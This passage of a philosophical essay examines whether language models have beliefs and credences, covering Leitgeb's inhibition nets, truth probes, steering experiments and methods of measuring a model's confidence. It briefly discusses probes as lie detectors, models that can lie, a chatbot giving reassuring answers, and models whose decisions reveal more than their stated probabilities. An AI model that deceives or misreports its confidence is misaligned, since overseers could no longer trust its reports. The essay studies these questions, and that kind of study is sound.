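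The table shows what each allows a person to believe in particular cases. Leitgeb's answers assume that the context sets a low enough threshold.

| Belief | Leitgeb | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, when the question is which ticket will win | no | no |
| The same, when the question is only whether ticket 1 will win | yes | no |
| Ticket 3 will lose Staffel's uneven lottery, where it has an 11% chance of winning | yes | no |
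| The museum wall is red, while she is also wondering which of 1,000 raffle tickets will win | no | yes |
| All 200 bridges are sound | no | yes |

Smith's account avoids critics' main objection to Leitgeb. Thinking about a raffle divides each world into 1,000 less probable ones, but the new worlds are as normal as the old one, so the belief about the wall survives. Smith's ranking also simplifies belief revision. If new evidence is compatible with everything a person is justified in believing, she keeps all those beliefs and adds only what follows from them together with the evidence, as AGM requires. But Smith has no rule for deciding which worlds are most normal that is comparably exact to Leitgeb's account of how his sets depend on probabilities.

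Someone could combine the two by believing only what is true throughout both sets. Her beliefs would still be closed under conjunction, each would be more likely than not, and none would rest on the odds alone. But she would have to give up the Lockean thesis, because she would no longer believe everything that reached her threshold. As in Leitgeb's theory, what she believed would also depend on how she partitioned the possibilities. If she distinguished every combination of sound and faulty bridges, she could believe as little about the 200 bridges together as the handbook's author could about her 500 statements.

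## Finding beliefs inside a neural network

Leitgeb and Smith both assume there is someone whose beliefs we want to assess. With a neural network, we first have to work out whether any of its internal activity amounts to a belief and, if so, what that belief is about. Leitgeb worked on a version of this problem before he developed his stability theory. From 2001, he published papers on inhibition nets, networks simple enough that we can follow every step of their computation and compare it with the rules of a logic.

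### A net that jumps to conclusions

An inhibition net consists of nodes that are either on or off. An excitatory connection leads from one node to another. An inhibitory connection leads from a node to an excitatory connection and blocks it whenever that node is on. The input holds certain nodes on. At each step, any other node is on if an active node excites it through an unblocked connection, and off otherwise. The net is in a stable state when another step would change nothing.

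Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* gives an example with four relevant nodes. He doesn't give them meanings, but we can label them "bird", "flies", "wings" and "penguin". "Bird" excites both "flies" and "wings", and "penguin" blocks the connection from "bird" to "flies".

| Input | Stable state |
|---|---|
| bird | bird, flies, wings |
| bird, penguin | bird, penguin, wings |
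| penguin | penguin |

With these labels, when the input is "bird", the net settles into a stable state that represents "flies" and "has wings". If the input also includes "penguin", the stable state still represents "has wings" but not "flies". Leitgeb treats the passage from input to stable state as a defeasible inference, meaning that further information can overturn it. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, in contrast to ordinary deductive logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

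The last row shows that the net doesn't count penguins as birds. We could fix this by adding an excitatory connection from "penguin" to "bird". The input "penguin" would then switch on "bird" at the first step and "wings" at the second, while "flies" stayed off.

Here, a state of the net is "stable" if its activity has stopped changing while the input stays the same. A stably high credence, by contrast, stays high when new information arrives. "Flies" is part of a stable state of the net, but adding one more input removes it.

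When a finite net has no loops, each input leads to exactly one stable state, whatever state the net was in before. Leitgeb writes Cl(s) for the stable state that the input s produces, and shows that it obeys four laws:

- Inclusion: s ⊆ Cl(s). The conclusions include the premises.
- Idempotence: Cl(Cl(s)) = Cl(s). Starting again from the conclusions produces nothing new.
- Cumulativity: if s ⊆ t ⊆ Cl(s), then Cl(t) = Cl(s). Adding a conclusion to the premises makes no difference, so "bird" and "wings" together lead to the same state as "bird" alone.
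- Loop: if each of several inputs is among the conclusions of the one before, and the first is among the conclusions of the last, then they all have the same conclusions.

These laws correspond to a logic called CL, which Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor described in 1990. Leitgeb proved that CL is sound and complete for loop-free nets, meaning that every such net satisfies its rules and any rule they all satisfy follows from CL. He later matched other classes of nets with four related logics. In a net with loops, two nodes may switch on and off together forever, so that the net never reaches a stable state.

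The result also covers more familiar networks. Kisby, Blanco and Moss report in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* that networks with weighted connections behave like inhibition nets if their nodes are either on or off and their connections don't form loops. Kisby and colleagues add a simple kind of learning, which strengthens the connections between nodes that are active together, and show that it changes what the network treats as plausible. They concede that on-or-off nodes are unrealistic. Activations in a language model take many intermediate values, so these theorems don't apply to it directly.

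The theorems also don't establish what a net's activity means. Labelling each node separately simplifies Leitgeb's approach, which assigns contents to patterns of activity across the whole net, but either way someone has to supply the interpretation. Kisby and colleagues, for example, stipulate in advance which set of nodes stands for the colour pink. As with the diagnostic program's CORRODED entry, changing the labels would not change how the net runs. The four nodes could just as well be labelled "it is Monday", "the post comes", "the shops are open" and "it is a public holiday". So the theorems show that such a net reasons sensibly if its states have suitable contents, but they don't show that its states have any content.

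How we interpret an inactive node can even affect whether the net is rational. When "penguin" joins "bird" in the input, the net drops "flies". AGM's Preservation postulate allows this only if the net previously disbelieved that the animal is a penguin. Whether it did depends on what the inactive "penguin" node meant, which we can't determine from the wiring. If it meant that the animal is not a penguin, the net satisfies Preservation in this case. If it meant only that the net had no information about penguins, the net violates Preservation.

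### Training a truth probe

Nobody assigned contents to the activations of a language model, so researchers have to look for them. If a model distinguishes true statements from false ones internally, its activations should differ in some systematic way between the two. Researchers look for the difference with a truth probe, which they usually train as follows:

1. They collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Penguins have wings" and "Penguins can fly".
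2. They feed each statement to the model and record its activations at a chosen layer, often at the last word.
3. They train a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the statement is true.
4. They test the classifier on statements that it did not see in training.

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* explains that the probe receives only the activations, not the text. The probe therefore cannot look up the answer, although the activations may still carry much information about the wording.

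For example, suppose the model had only two activations, with values (3, 1) for "Penguins have wings" and (1, 2) for "Penguins can fly". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If its weights are 1 and −1, the scores are 2 and −1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns each score x into a probability, which is 0.88 for the statement about wings and 0.27 for the one about flying. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The probe assigns a higher probability to statements whose activations lie further along it. The same arithmetic applies to real models, which have thousands of activations at each layer.

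A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can use the model's activations to separate the true statements in the test from the false ones. It doesn't show that the model itself uses this information, or that the classifier is detecting truth rather than some other property that differs between the two groups.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what else an internal state would have to do to count as a belief. They look inside the model partly because they can't measure its credences through betting, as is standard with humans. A model can't receive its winnings, and it's unclear whether it would want them. But researchers can record every activation, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state, none of which they can do with a person.

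They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should have true beliefs, the representation mostly marks true statements as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together. If it marks a statement as true, it marks the negation as false and a rewording as true, and it also works for combinations such as "A and B".
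- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model tends to use it, in the way it would use a belief, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though people have plenty of false beliefs. They compare finding a model's beliefs to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, and leave monetary policy until we understand her better. Once a probe works on easy questions, we can use it to find the model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained entirely on lies could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. But it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true.

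This limits researchers to statements whose truth is settled, which rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But among settled statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that detected one of these properties would score just as well as one that detected truth.

The coherence standard makes rationality a requirement for having beliefs. Interpretationists accept this requirement, but representationalists need not. Even so, a probe with inconsistent results would give us little reason to think it had found any beliefs.

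Uniformity is the hardest of the four conditions to defend as a requirement for belief itself. If a woman's brain stored her beliefs about bridges and birds in different ways, she would still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the requirement as pragmatic, because without it we couldn't tell where to look for a belief about a new subject. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

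### Probes that fail on negations

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes did well on their test statements, none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested the method on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Negating a set of common facts lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The exact figure depended on the layer and the training method, and accuracy fell this far even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

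A probe can be accurate on one set of statements and still fail on coherence. It may have learned only to detect whether a sentence pairs things that belong together, like Paris and the capital of France, in which case it would misjudge sentences that contain the word "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that trains a probe for coherence without telling it which statements are true. The probe gives a probability p₊ to a statement and p₋ to its negation, and training minimises

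(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything 0.5. A perfect probe would give 1 to the true member of each pair and 0 to the false one. But a probe that got every pair the wrong way round would score just as well. So would a probe that detected what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, provided that the stories determine which member of each pair is true. The method also generalised badly to negated sentences.

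*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* reports the results of these tests on LLaMA 30b, a model that Meta released in 2023. The journal version dates from 2025, but its evidence comes from a much weaker model than those in use today. However, the point that several properties can pass the same test does not depend on the model.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) is more optimistic about coherence as a test, and holds that accidental correlates of truth would not be coherent. This seems right for superficial properties such as word association, which testing negated sentences would quickly reveal. It is less convincing for the property of being believed by most educated people, because their opinions are roughly consistent and a probe that detected them would be too.

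Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to the early failures by using cleaner sets of simple statements. They still found that the truth direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" sometimes differed from the direction for their negations. One explanation they offered was that a model might represent truth separately for different types of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein count this finding as weak evidence against uniformity. More encouragingly, they also note that probes for more complicated sentences worked better at later layers. We would expect this if a model assessed "A" and "B" before "A and B", and a method of reading beliefs could take that order into account.

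### Truth or likely text

True statements are often more common in text than false ones, so a truth probe might only be detecting whether a sentence is likely. A commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise* describes a way to check this using Marks and Tegmark's negated statements. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but it can be more likely than the true statement "The city of Beijing is not in Peru", because a text that mentions Beijing is more likely to mention China than Peru. The correlation between a negated statement's truth and its likelihood according to LLaMA-2-70B was −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for statements about Spanish translations. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore tend to get these statements wrong, yet truth probes often still worked on them.

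Research on hidden processes addresses a similar question about degrees of confidence. Suppose a machine is in one of two modes. In both modes, the next letter it prints is equally likely to be A or B. After that, it prints only A's in one mode and only B's in the other. An observer can give the right odds for the next letter without knowing how likely each mode is, but needs those probabilities to predict later letters. In this literature, a "belief state" is the set of probabilities for the hidden states (here, the two modes), given everything printed so far.

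*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover such probabilities from the activations of off-the-shelf language models. The researchers gave the models long sequences and recorded activations after at least 15,000 tokens. They fitted each probe to 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. They also compared the results with those expected if the model tracked only next-token probabilities. For one process, Mess3, a linear probe cannot distinguish those probabilities from the belief states, and the activations showed no extra information, as expected.

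These belief states behave more like credences than a true-or-false label does. However, the researchers fitted a separate probe to each sequence, so the result doesn't show that one probe works across subjects. Recovering the probabilities also doesn't show that the model uses them.

### Changing the state

To test whether a model uses the truth direction, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. This is called steering, and the simplest method is to add some multiple of the direction. In the example with two activations, "Penguins can fly" had the values (1, 2) and a score of −1. Adding the direction (1, −1) once gives (2, 1), which has a score of 1, so the probe gives the statement a probability of 0.73. If the model also starts to answer that penguins can fly, the direction affects its answers.

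Marks and Tegmark ran such an experiment. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, recorded the probabilities it gave to the two answers, and then shifted its activations from the pattern for truth towards the pattern for falsity, or the reverse. Herrmann and Levinstein regard a systematic effect on the answers as evidence that the model uses these patterns. But a shift that only changed how likely the model was to output the word "True" would have the same effect. A belief should also affect output that doesn't contain the words "true" or "false".

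*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) provides some evidence of this broader role. The paper examines when a model retracts an answer it has just given. Steering the model's activations towards the pattern for an incorrect answer made it more likely to check the answer further and changed which earlier words it drew on. This is closer to what we expect from a person who comes to believe she has made a mistake.

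Yang also found that the state that predicts retraction often doesn't match what the model appears to know when asked a plain factual question. So a model could name the wrong capital, fail to retract it, and still give the right one when asked separately. We could say that it has the knowledge but isn't using it, or that it has two conflicting beliefs. We could also doubt that it has any settled belief about the capital.

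Another test involves reasoning. *Truth-value judgment in language models* shifts the activations for a premise and checks whether the probability of a related conclusion changes as it should. For example, if we make a model treat "all the cables are corroded" as true, the probability of "cable 3 is corroded" should rise. We wouldn't expect this result from a direction that only affected the final answer. However, the method uses the same direction to shift the premise and to assess the conclusion, so it would still help to check whether the model's advice about lorries also changes.

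Use is hard to test because, as interpretationists stress, what a believer does also depends on what she wants. Researchers can't fully predict how changing a belief would affect a model's output without knowing what else influences the output, and nobody has a complete account of those other influences for a large model.

### Beliefs in the attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply all four standards together in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They use linear probes with controls, which help separate what the model represents from what the probe could learn by itself. They train some probes on the residual stream, the main set of values that each layer passes to the next, and others on single attention heads, the small components that move information from earlier words to later ones.

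The results support accuracy and use most strongly. Large models were highly sensitive to truth. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, so these models used the information that the probes found.

Coherence was only moderate. It was measured with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often the statements are true, and by testing probes on different sets of statements from those used in training. The result is hard to interpret because people aren't perfectly coherent either, and the theories of belief disagree about how much incoherence a believer can have.

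On uniformity, they found truth directions that were consistent across subjects when they trained the probes on varied data. This is more encouraging than the finding that the directions differed between ordinary and negated statements. Still, training on many subjects encourages a probe to pick up whatever those subjects have in common. A more demanding test would be to try the probe on a kind of subject absent from its training data.

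The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, which explains the title. If a few heads carry most of the relevant information, researchers could change them without disturbing much else. But finding where a state is does not establish what it represents. Similarly, we can know exactly which node is on in an inhibition net without knowing whether the net is reasoning about penguins or public holidays.

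Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state counts as a belief if it plays a basic version of belief's causal role. Their evidence fits that conclusion well, but it wouldn't persuade Smithies, who holds that belief requires a capacity for consciousness, or Davidson, who holds that it requires the concept of belief.

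### What a truth direction might not be

A direction that does well on all four standards might still represent something other than what the model itself takes to be true. Language models also represent what other people believe. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found that these representations have structure but are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that editing them can correct a model's mistakes about what someone believes. Most of the statements used to train truth probes are both true and widely believed, so a direction that represents what most people believe could pass many of the same tests. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements on which the model has good evidence that most people are wrong.

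A truth probe also needs a sentence to classify. When it classifies "cable 3 is corroded" as true, the model has just processed those words, so the test is more like asking an engineer to consider a claim than like finding a belief she already had. Her standing belief that the cable is corroded would also make her avoid the bridge when nobody had mentioned the cable. To find something similar in a language model, researchers would have to show that the state detected by the probe is active, or affects the output, when the user asks only for the quickest route across the river.

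Probes improve on the labels in the bird example in that their labels can be tested. We can call a node "penguin" or "public holiday", and nothing the net does will show that we are wrong. A researcher who labels a direction "truth" has to predict how it will respond to new statements and what effect steering it will have. The early probes failed because such predictions were false.

Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no internal state met their standards, attributing beliefs to language models would not be very helpful. A dispositionalist need not agree, because on her view a model could have beliefs even if its activations contained no truth direction.

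## Measuring credence in language models

Truth probes need access to a model's activations, which outside researchers lack for many commercial models. These researchers can still estimate a credence from the model's output in four main ways. They can measure the probability of "yes" as the answer to a question, ask the question many times and count the answers, ask the model to state a probability, or offer it a bet.

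Suppose a chatbot has an inspection report in its context, and an engineer wants to know its credence that cable 3 is corroded. The four methods could give her four different numbers, and she would need a reason to think any of them was a credence.

### From tokens to propositions

The probability that a text continues with "corroded" depends partly on the wording and the kind of text, as with "The bridge is safe", so it is not a credence that the cable is corroded.

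Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to get from tokens to propositions by asking a question. They call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. The prompt is "Is it the case that cable 3 is corroded?", and we look at how the model is likely to answer. For example:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.05 |
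| "No" | 0.12 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.03 |
| Anything else, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot say" | 0.25 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.55, but this is too low to be the credence because "indeed" also affirms the proposition. Adding up all the ways of agreeing gives 0.60. That is still too low, because a quarter of the probability goes to answers that avoid the question. If a model evaded nine questions in ten, its credence could never exceed 0.1 by this measure, however one-sided its other answers were. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compare agreeing only with disagreeing. If as(p) is the total probability of agreeing with p and ds(p) is the total probability of disagreeing, the credence is

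cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

In the example, this is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice, which gives 0.55 / 0.67, or about 0.82.

A definition of credence that compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" leaves out answers such as "I am quite sure that it is". If such hedges helped to determine a model's credence, the definition would partly settle whether the model's hedges match its credences, which is a separate question. But leaving them out can distort the result. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to "I'm not sure", 0.04 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no". The probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" is 0.80, although the model would express uncertainty in 95% of its answers.

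Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same ratio for a similar reason. "Yes" and "no" count because of what they mean, but "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". They add that rewording the question, for instance as "Is it true that cable 3 is corroded?", can change the model's probabilities, and that nothing makes one wording the right one.

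The Minimal Assent Connection also takes answers at face value, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it won't work for models that can lie. It could give the wrong result for the reassuring chatbot that puts new cables in the repair budget.

### Repeated answers, stated numbers and bets

Counting answers seems simpler. In Keeling and Street's example, researchers ask a model 100 times who directed the film *Fight Club*. If it outputs "David Fincher" 95 times, they infer that the model has a credence of around 0.95 that Fincher directed it.

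But the count depends on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature, which controls how predictable the model's output is. At a temperature of T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" rises to 0.94, and at 2 it falls to 0.67. Another setting limits sampling to the most probable tokens. If the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds 0.75, then at a temperature of 1 only "yes" is left, and the model answers "yes" every time.

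Keeling and Street think we can avoid these distortions by using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens. But for one-word answers, the frequencies then approach the token probabilities, so counting becomes a slower way of measuring the same thing. Counting measures something different if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the count then reflects how often that reasoning ends in "yes".

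People don't express their credences through how often they give each answer. An engineer with a credence of 0.8 that a cable is corroded will say "probably" every time she is asked, rather than "no" one time in five. Keeling and Street point out more generally that nobody has explained why a model's credences should appear in the distribution of its answers.

It also matters whether the repeated answers share a context. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had a model produce a sequence of answers to the same multiple-choice question. The model's own earlier answers aren't new evidence about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't tend to move in any direction as the sequence grows. They drifted at first, but settled after enough answers. Anyone who wanted a single credence from this procedure would have to choose between the first distribution and the settled one.

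A verbalised probability is one that the model states in its output. "There is an 80% chance that cable 3 is corroded" seems to be a claim about a chance. Hofweber and colleagues point out that having a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is different from believing that the chance of this is 99%. A model can also output a number, just as it can output any sentence, without having the attitude it expresses.

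A bet tests whether the probability a model states also guides its choices. Researchers usually describe a hypothetical bet and see whether the model recommends taking it. This method has the familiar problems of measuring people's credences by bets, and the model's answer may also reflect what people write about gambling.

### Keeling and Street's scepticism

Keeling and Street defend three claims about attributing credences to language models. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. The researchers can't just be describing next-token probabilities, because they attribute credences about film directors and other things that aren't tokens. Many of them also want models to be honest about their own confidence, not just to produce useful numbers, and they recognise that a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities by imitating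 a well-calibrated person.

The metaphysical claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated building through text commands and then describes the layout might do so because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, or because it relies on statistical patterns in language that don't amount to credences. Keeling and Street don't think evidence from truth probes settles this. A probe could succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to vary with the truth, and a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

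Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may not track them, in which case most of the credences that researchers attribute to models would be wrong. They argue that the probabilities a model states in its answers are unreliable because the program picks the number partly at random, so whether it matches the model's credence is a matter of chance.

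That argument shows less than it seems to, because a measurement can vary and still be informative. Bathroom scales that vary by half a kilogram between weighings still show roughly what someone weighs. How informative the reports are depends on the size of the random errors, which we can estimate by asking again. Keeling and Street accept that an average over many reports could be informative, but they still want an account of the mechanism that connects the reports to credences.

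We don't have a detailed account of that mechanism for people either. We trust someone who says she is 80% sure because her other statements, plans and bets usually fit that figure, though human reports aren't perfect. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts an exchange in which an audience member objects to talk of a model's beliefs, and the speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. If a model's verbalised probabilities fitted its other outputs as well as a person's do, we would have much the same reason to trust them, at least as a guide to its behaviour.

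### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's outputs fit together. They reason that if a model has a credence, or degree of belief, about a case, a single hidden number should explain its answers to many different questions about that case. They don't treat its answer to any one prompt as its credence.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

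- In the medical domain, the model receives a patient's profile from a US health survey, including age, body mass index and smoking status. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, the model receives everything that one ordinary player could have seen so far in a game between language models. The unknown is whether another player is a werewolf.
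- In the scientific domain, the model receives a description of two conditions in a social science experiment. The unknown is whether the average result was higher in the first condition.

Each of nine models received 16 prompts about each case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, another for a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a third for one of five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. All 16 asked the model to give its reasoning first.

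One decision came without further guidance. The other twelve formed four sets of three, and the prompts within each set should all get the same answer. In one set, the first prompt says to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second says that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. In each case, expected value favours acting when the probability is above 20%. The other sets used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

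Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, for each case. Verbalised probabilities vary randomly around z. The probability of a positive decision on prompt j follows

logit Pr(yes on prompt j) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are fixed for each prompt, with β above zero. A higher z therefore always makes a positive decision more likely. The decision threshold is the value of z at which both answers are equally likely, and β controls how sharply the model switches there. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and z is 0.3, the patient gets screened 63% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 4.

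Without these restrictions, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also added a second hidden number and allowed more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions. A second number should have helped if the decisions had also depended on something that varied from patient to patient but was unrelated to the disease.

They estimated α and β on 80% of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ordering), and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions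 account for.

For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores generally followed a standard capability ranking. The strong models came close to switching at a definite threshold, while the weak ones were only somewhat more likely to act when z was higher.

They also predicted decisions for a kind of prompt or a domain left out of the fitting, which is harder. For the most capable models, the predictions still put the decisions in almost the right order, with R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This means, for instance, that the way a model's decisions depend on its credences about kidney patients also holds for werewolves. For weaker models, these predictions were considerably less accurate than the original ones.

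Some results for weak models are less secure because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case where they couldn't read all 16 answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, but they lost almost no cases for the strongest models.

### One stated probability, and three ways to put a decision

Smolin and Wilder tested how well a single verbalised probability predicts a model's other answers. They predicted each of those answers twice, first from the stated probability alone and then from all the answers except the one they were predicting. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set, measured by how far concordance rose above chance (0.5). For example, if the full set gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. In weak models, the stated probability was a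 much poorer summary of the other answers.

This is good evidence against one of Keeling and Street's worries. Each stated number was sampled only once, at a temperature of 1, yet in the best models it predicted the other answers almost as well as those answers predicted one another. The result doesn't address their other worry, that a model stating a number might not be reporting a mental state.

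A model can also rank cases consistently without using the probability scale correctly. Smolin and Wilder show thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of them, came closest to switching where the prompt told it to, and it switched in nearly the same place for all three versions of a decision. Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B less closely still. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder do not judge whether this is irrational, since a cautious agent might treat bets differently.

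They conclude that even weaker models have something like degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. A nurse might be in a similar position if she could tell which of two patients was more likely to be ill but had little idea what "20%" meant. If we measured her credences by bets alone, we would rank them roughly correctly but get the numbers wrong.

### Different reasoning, different credences

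A model's weights stay the same between conversations, but its reasoning varies. To measure the effect of this variation, Smolin and Wilder gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 cases per domain. They had each model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times from the same point in each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

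About half of the variation in a model's answers about a given case came from differences between the passages they followed. Two instances given the same patient's profile might therefore reach credences of 0.2 and 0.35 only because they reasoned differently.

In a second test, they collected all 16 answers after each of 20 passages per case. Answers from one branch usually helped predict answers from another, but answers from the same branch generally predicted better, sometimes much better. So the weights determine a good deal of a model's credence about a case, and the rest depends on the instance. An engineer who asks for a chatbot's credence about cable 3 may get one answer before the chatbot has worked through the report and a different one afterwards.

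### What successful prediction shows about belief

Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that attributing beliefs to a system is useful when its behavior is orderly enough to predict, a view that closely resembles interpretationism. At one extreme, it makes no sense to attribute beliefs to an agent whose responses in one situation reveal nothing about its responses in another. At the other, an agent follows decision theory so perfectly that a few quantities are enough to predict everything it does.

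But a simple risk calculator could pass much of the test. Suppose it computes a kidney patient's risk from age and blood pressure, displays the risk, and recommends screening when the risk exceeds a threshold the user enters. One hidden number would explain all its outputs on the medical cases, yet most people would not say that the calculator believed anything about the patient. The calculator would fail in the other two domains, which suggests that a model seems like a believer partly because of its breadth, and not just because of the accuracy of the predictions in one domain.

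The successful predictions also don't fully settle what z represents. It could track other people's opinions, as a truth direction could. In the medical domain, it might be an estimate of what a typical doctor would say.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Their tests also involve only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Whatever z measures, it isn't outright belief. A model that recommends screening every patient with at least a 5% chance of kidney disease need not believe that any particular patient has it.

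### Which models ought to be coherent

The method could find a well-behaved credence in each of two propositions even if the credences were inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model with a credence of 0.80 that cable 3 is corroded also has a credence of 0.40 that it isn't. Hofweber and colleagues count both as credences because their definition doesn't require the numbers to obey the probability axioms. They think that whether the model should have different credences is a separate question, and that the answer depends on how developers trained it.

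Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if the norms of rationality don't apply to it, as with a toaster. They say that models that have only been through pretraining are also arational. Humans learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but these models are trained to predict text by people who contradict one another, so being consistent could make them worse at prediction.

They think coherence norms apply once a model's internal states have the function of being true. Like Mollo and Millière, they think post-training can give the states this function. They add that developers might also do so by deliberately selecting true text for pretraining, or by connecting the model to the world through a camera.

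Given the aim of truth, an argument from accuracy applies to models as it does to people. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Compare the model's credences with a coherent alternative:

| Credence that the cable is corroded, and that it is not | Score if it is corroded | Score if it is not |
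|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the state of the cable. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any credences that violate the probability axioms have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible situation, while coherent credences have no such alternative.

Even so, it can be hard to tell whether an incoherent chatbot is failing to meet the norm of coherence or accurately modelling inconsistent text, as it was first trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues report a companion study that pretrained a new model on partly artificial text with a known degree of incoherence, and the model's probabilities tracked that degree. They take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms affect models, but a model whose only aim was to reproduce its data would also track it.

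They don't think the norm of conditionalization applies to models yet, because it is unclear what counts as a model's evidence. This seems too strict. An inspection report in a chatbot's context is evidence about the cable, much as it would be for an engineer who had read the report but never visited the bridge.

### Tests of coherence

Some experiments test whether a model's decisions draw on information that its verbalised probability doesn't reveal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, study diagnosis in four medical settings. They ask models for a probability and a decision about the same patient in separate contexts, so that neither answer can influence the other. They assume only that the value of each action depends on whether the patient is ill, so they don't need to know the models' preferences.

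For example, suppose a model recommends treating half of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of a disease. If 40% of the patients it would treat are ill, and only 20% of the others, its decisions reflect information about the patients that its stated probability leaves out. In the authors' phrase, such models must "know more than they say". If 30% were the model's true credence, and its decisions depended on the disease only through that credence, the disease would be equally common in both groups.

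An agent that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add a second one. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. They prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour is compatible with that of a roughly rational agent who has the stated credences. They find that the models' stated probabilities left out some information, but only a little in the strongest models.

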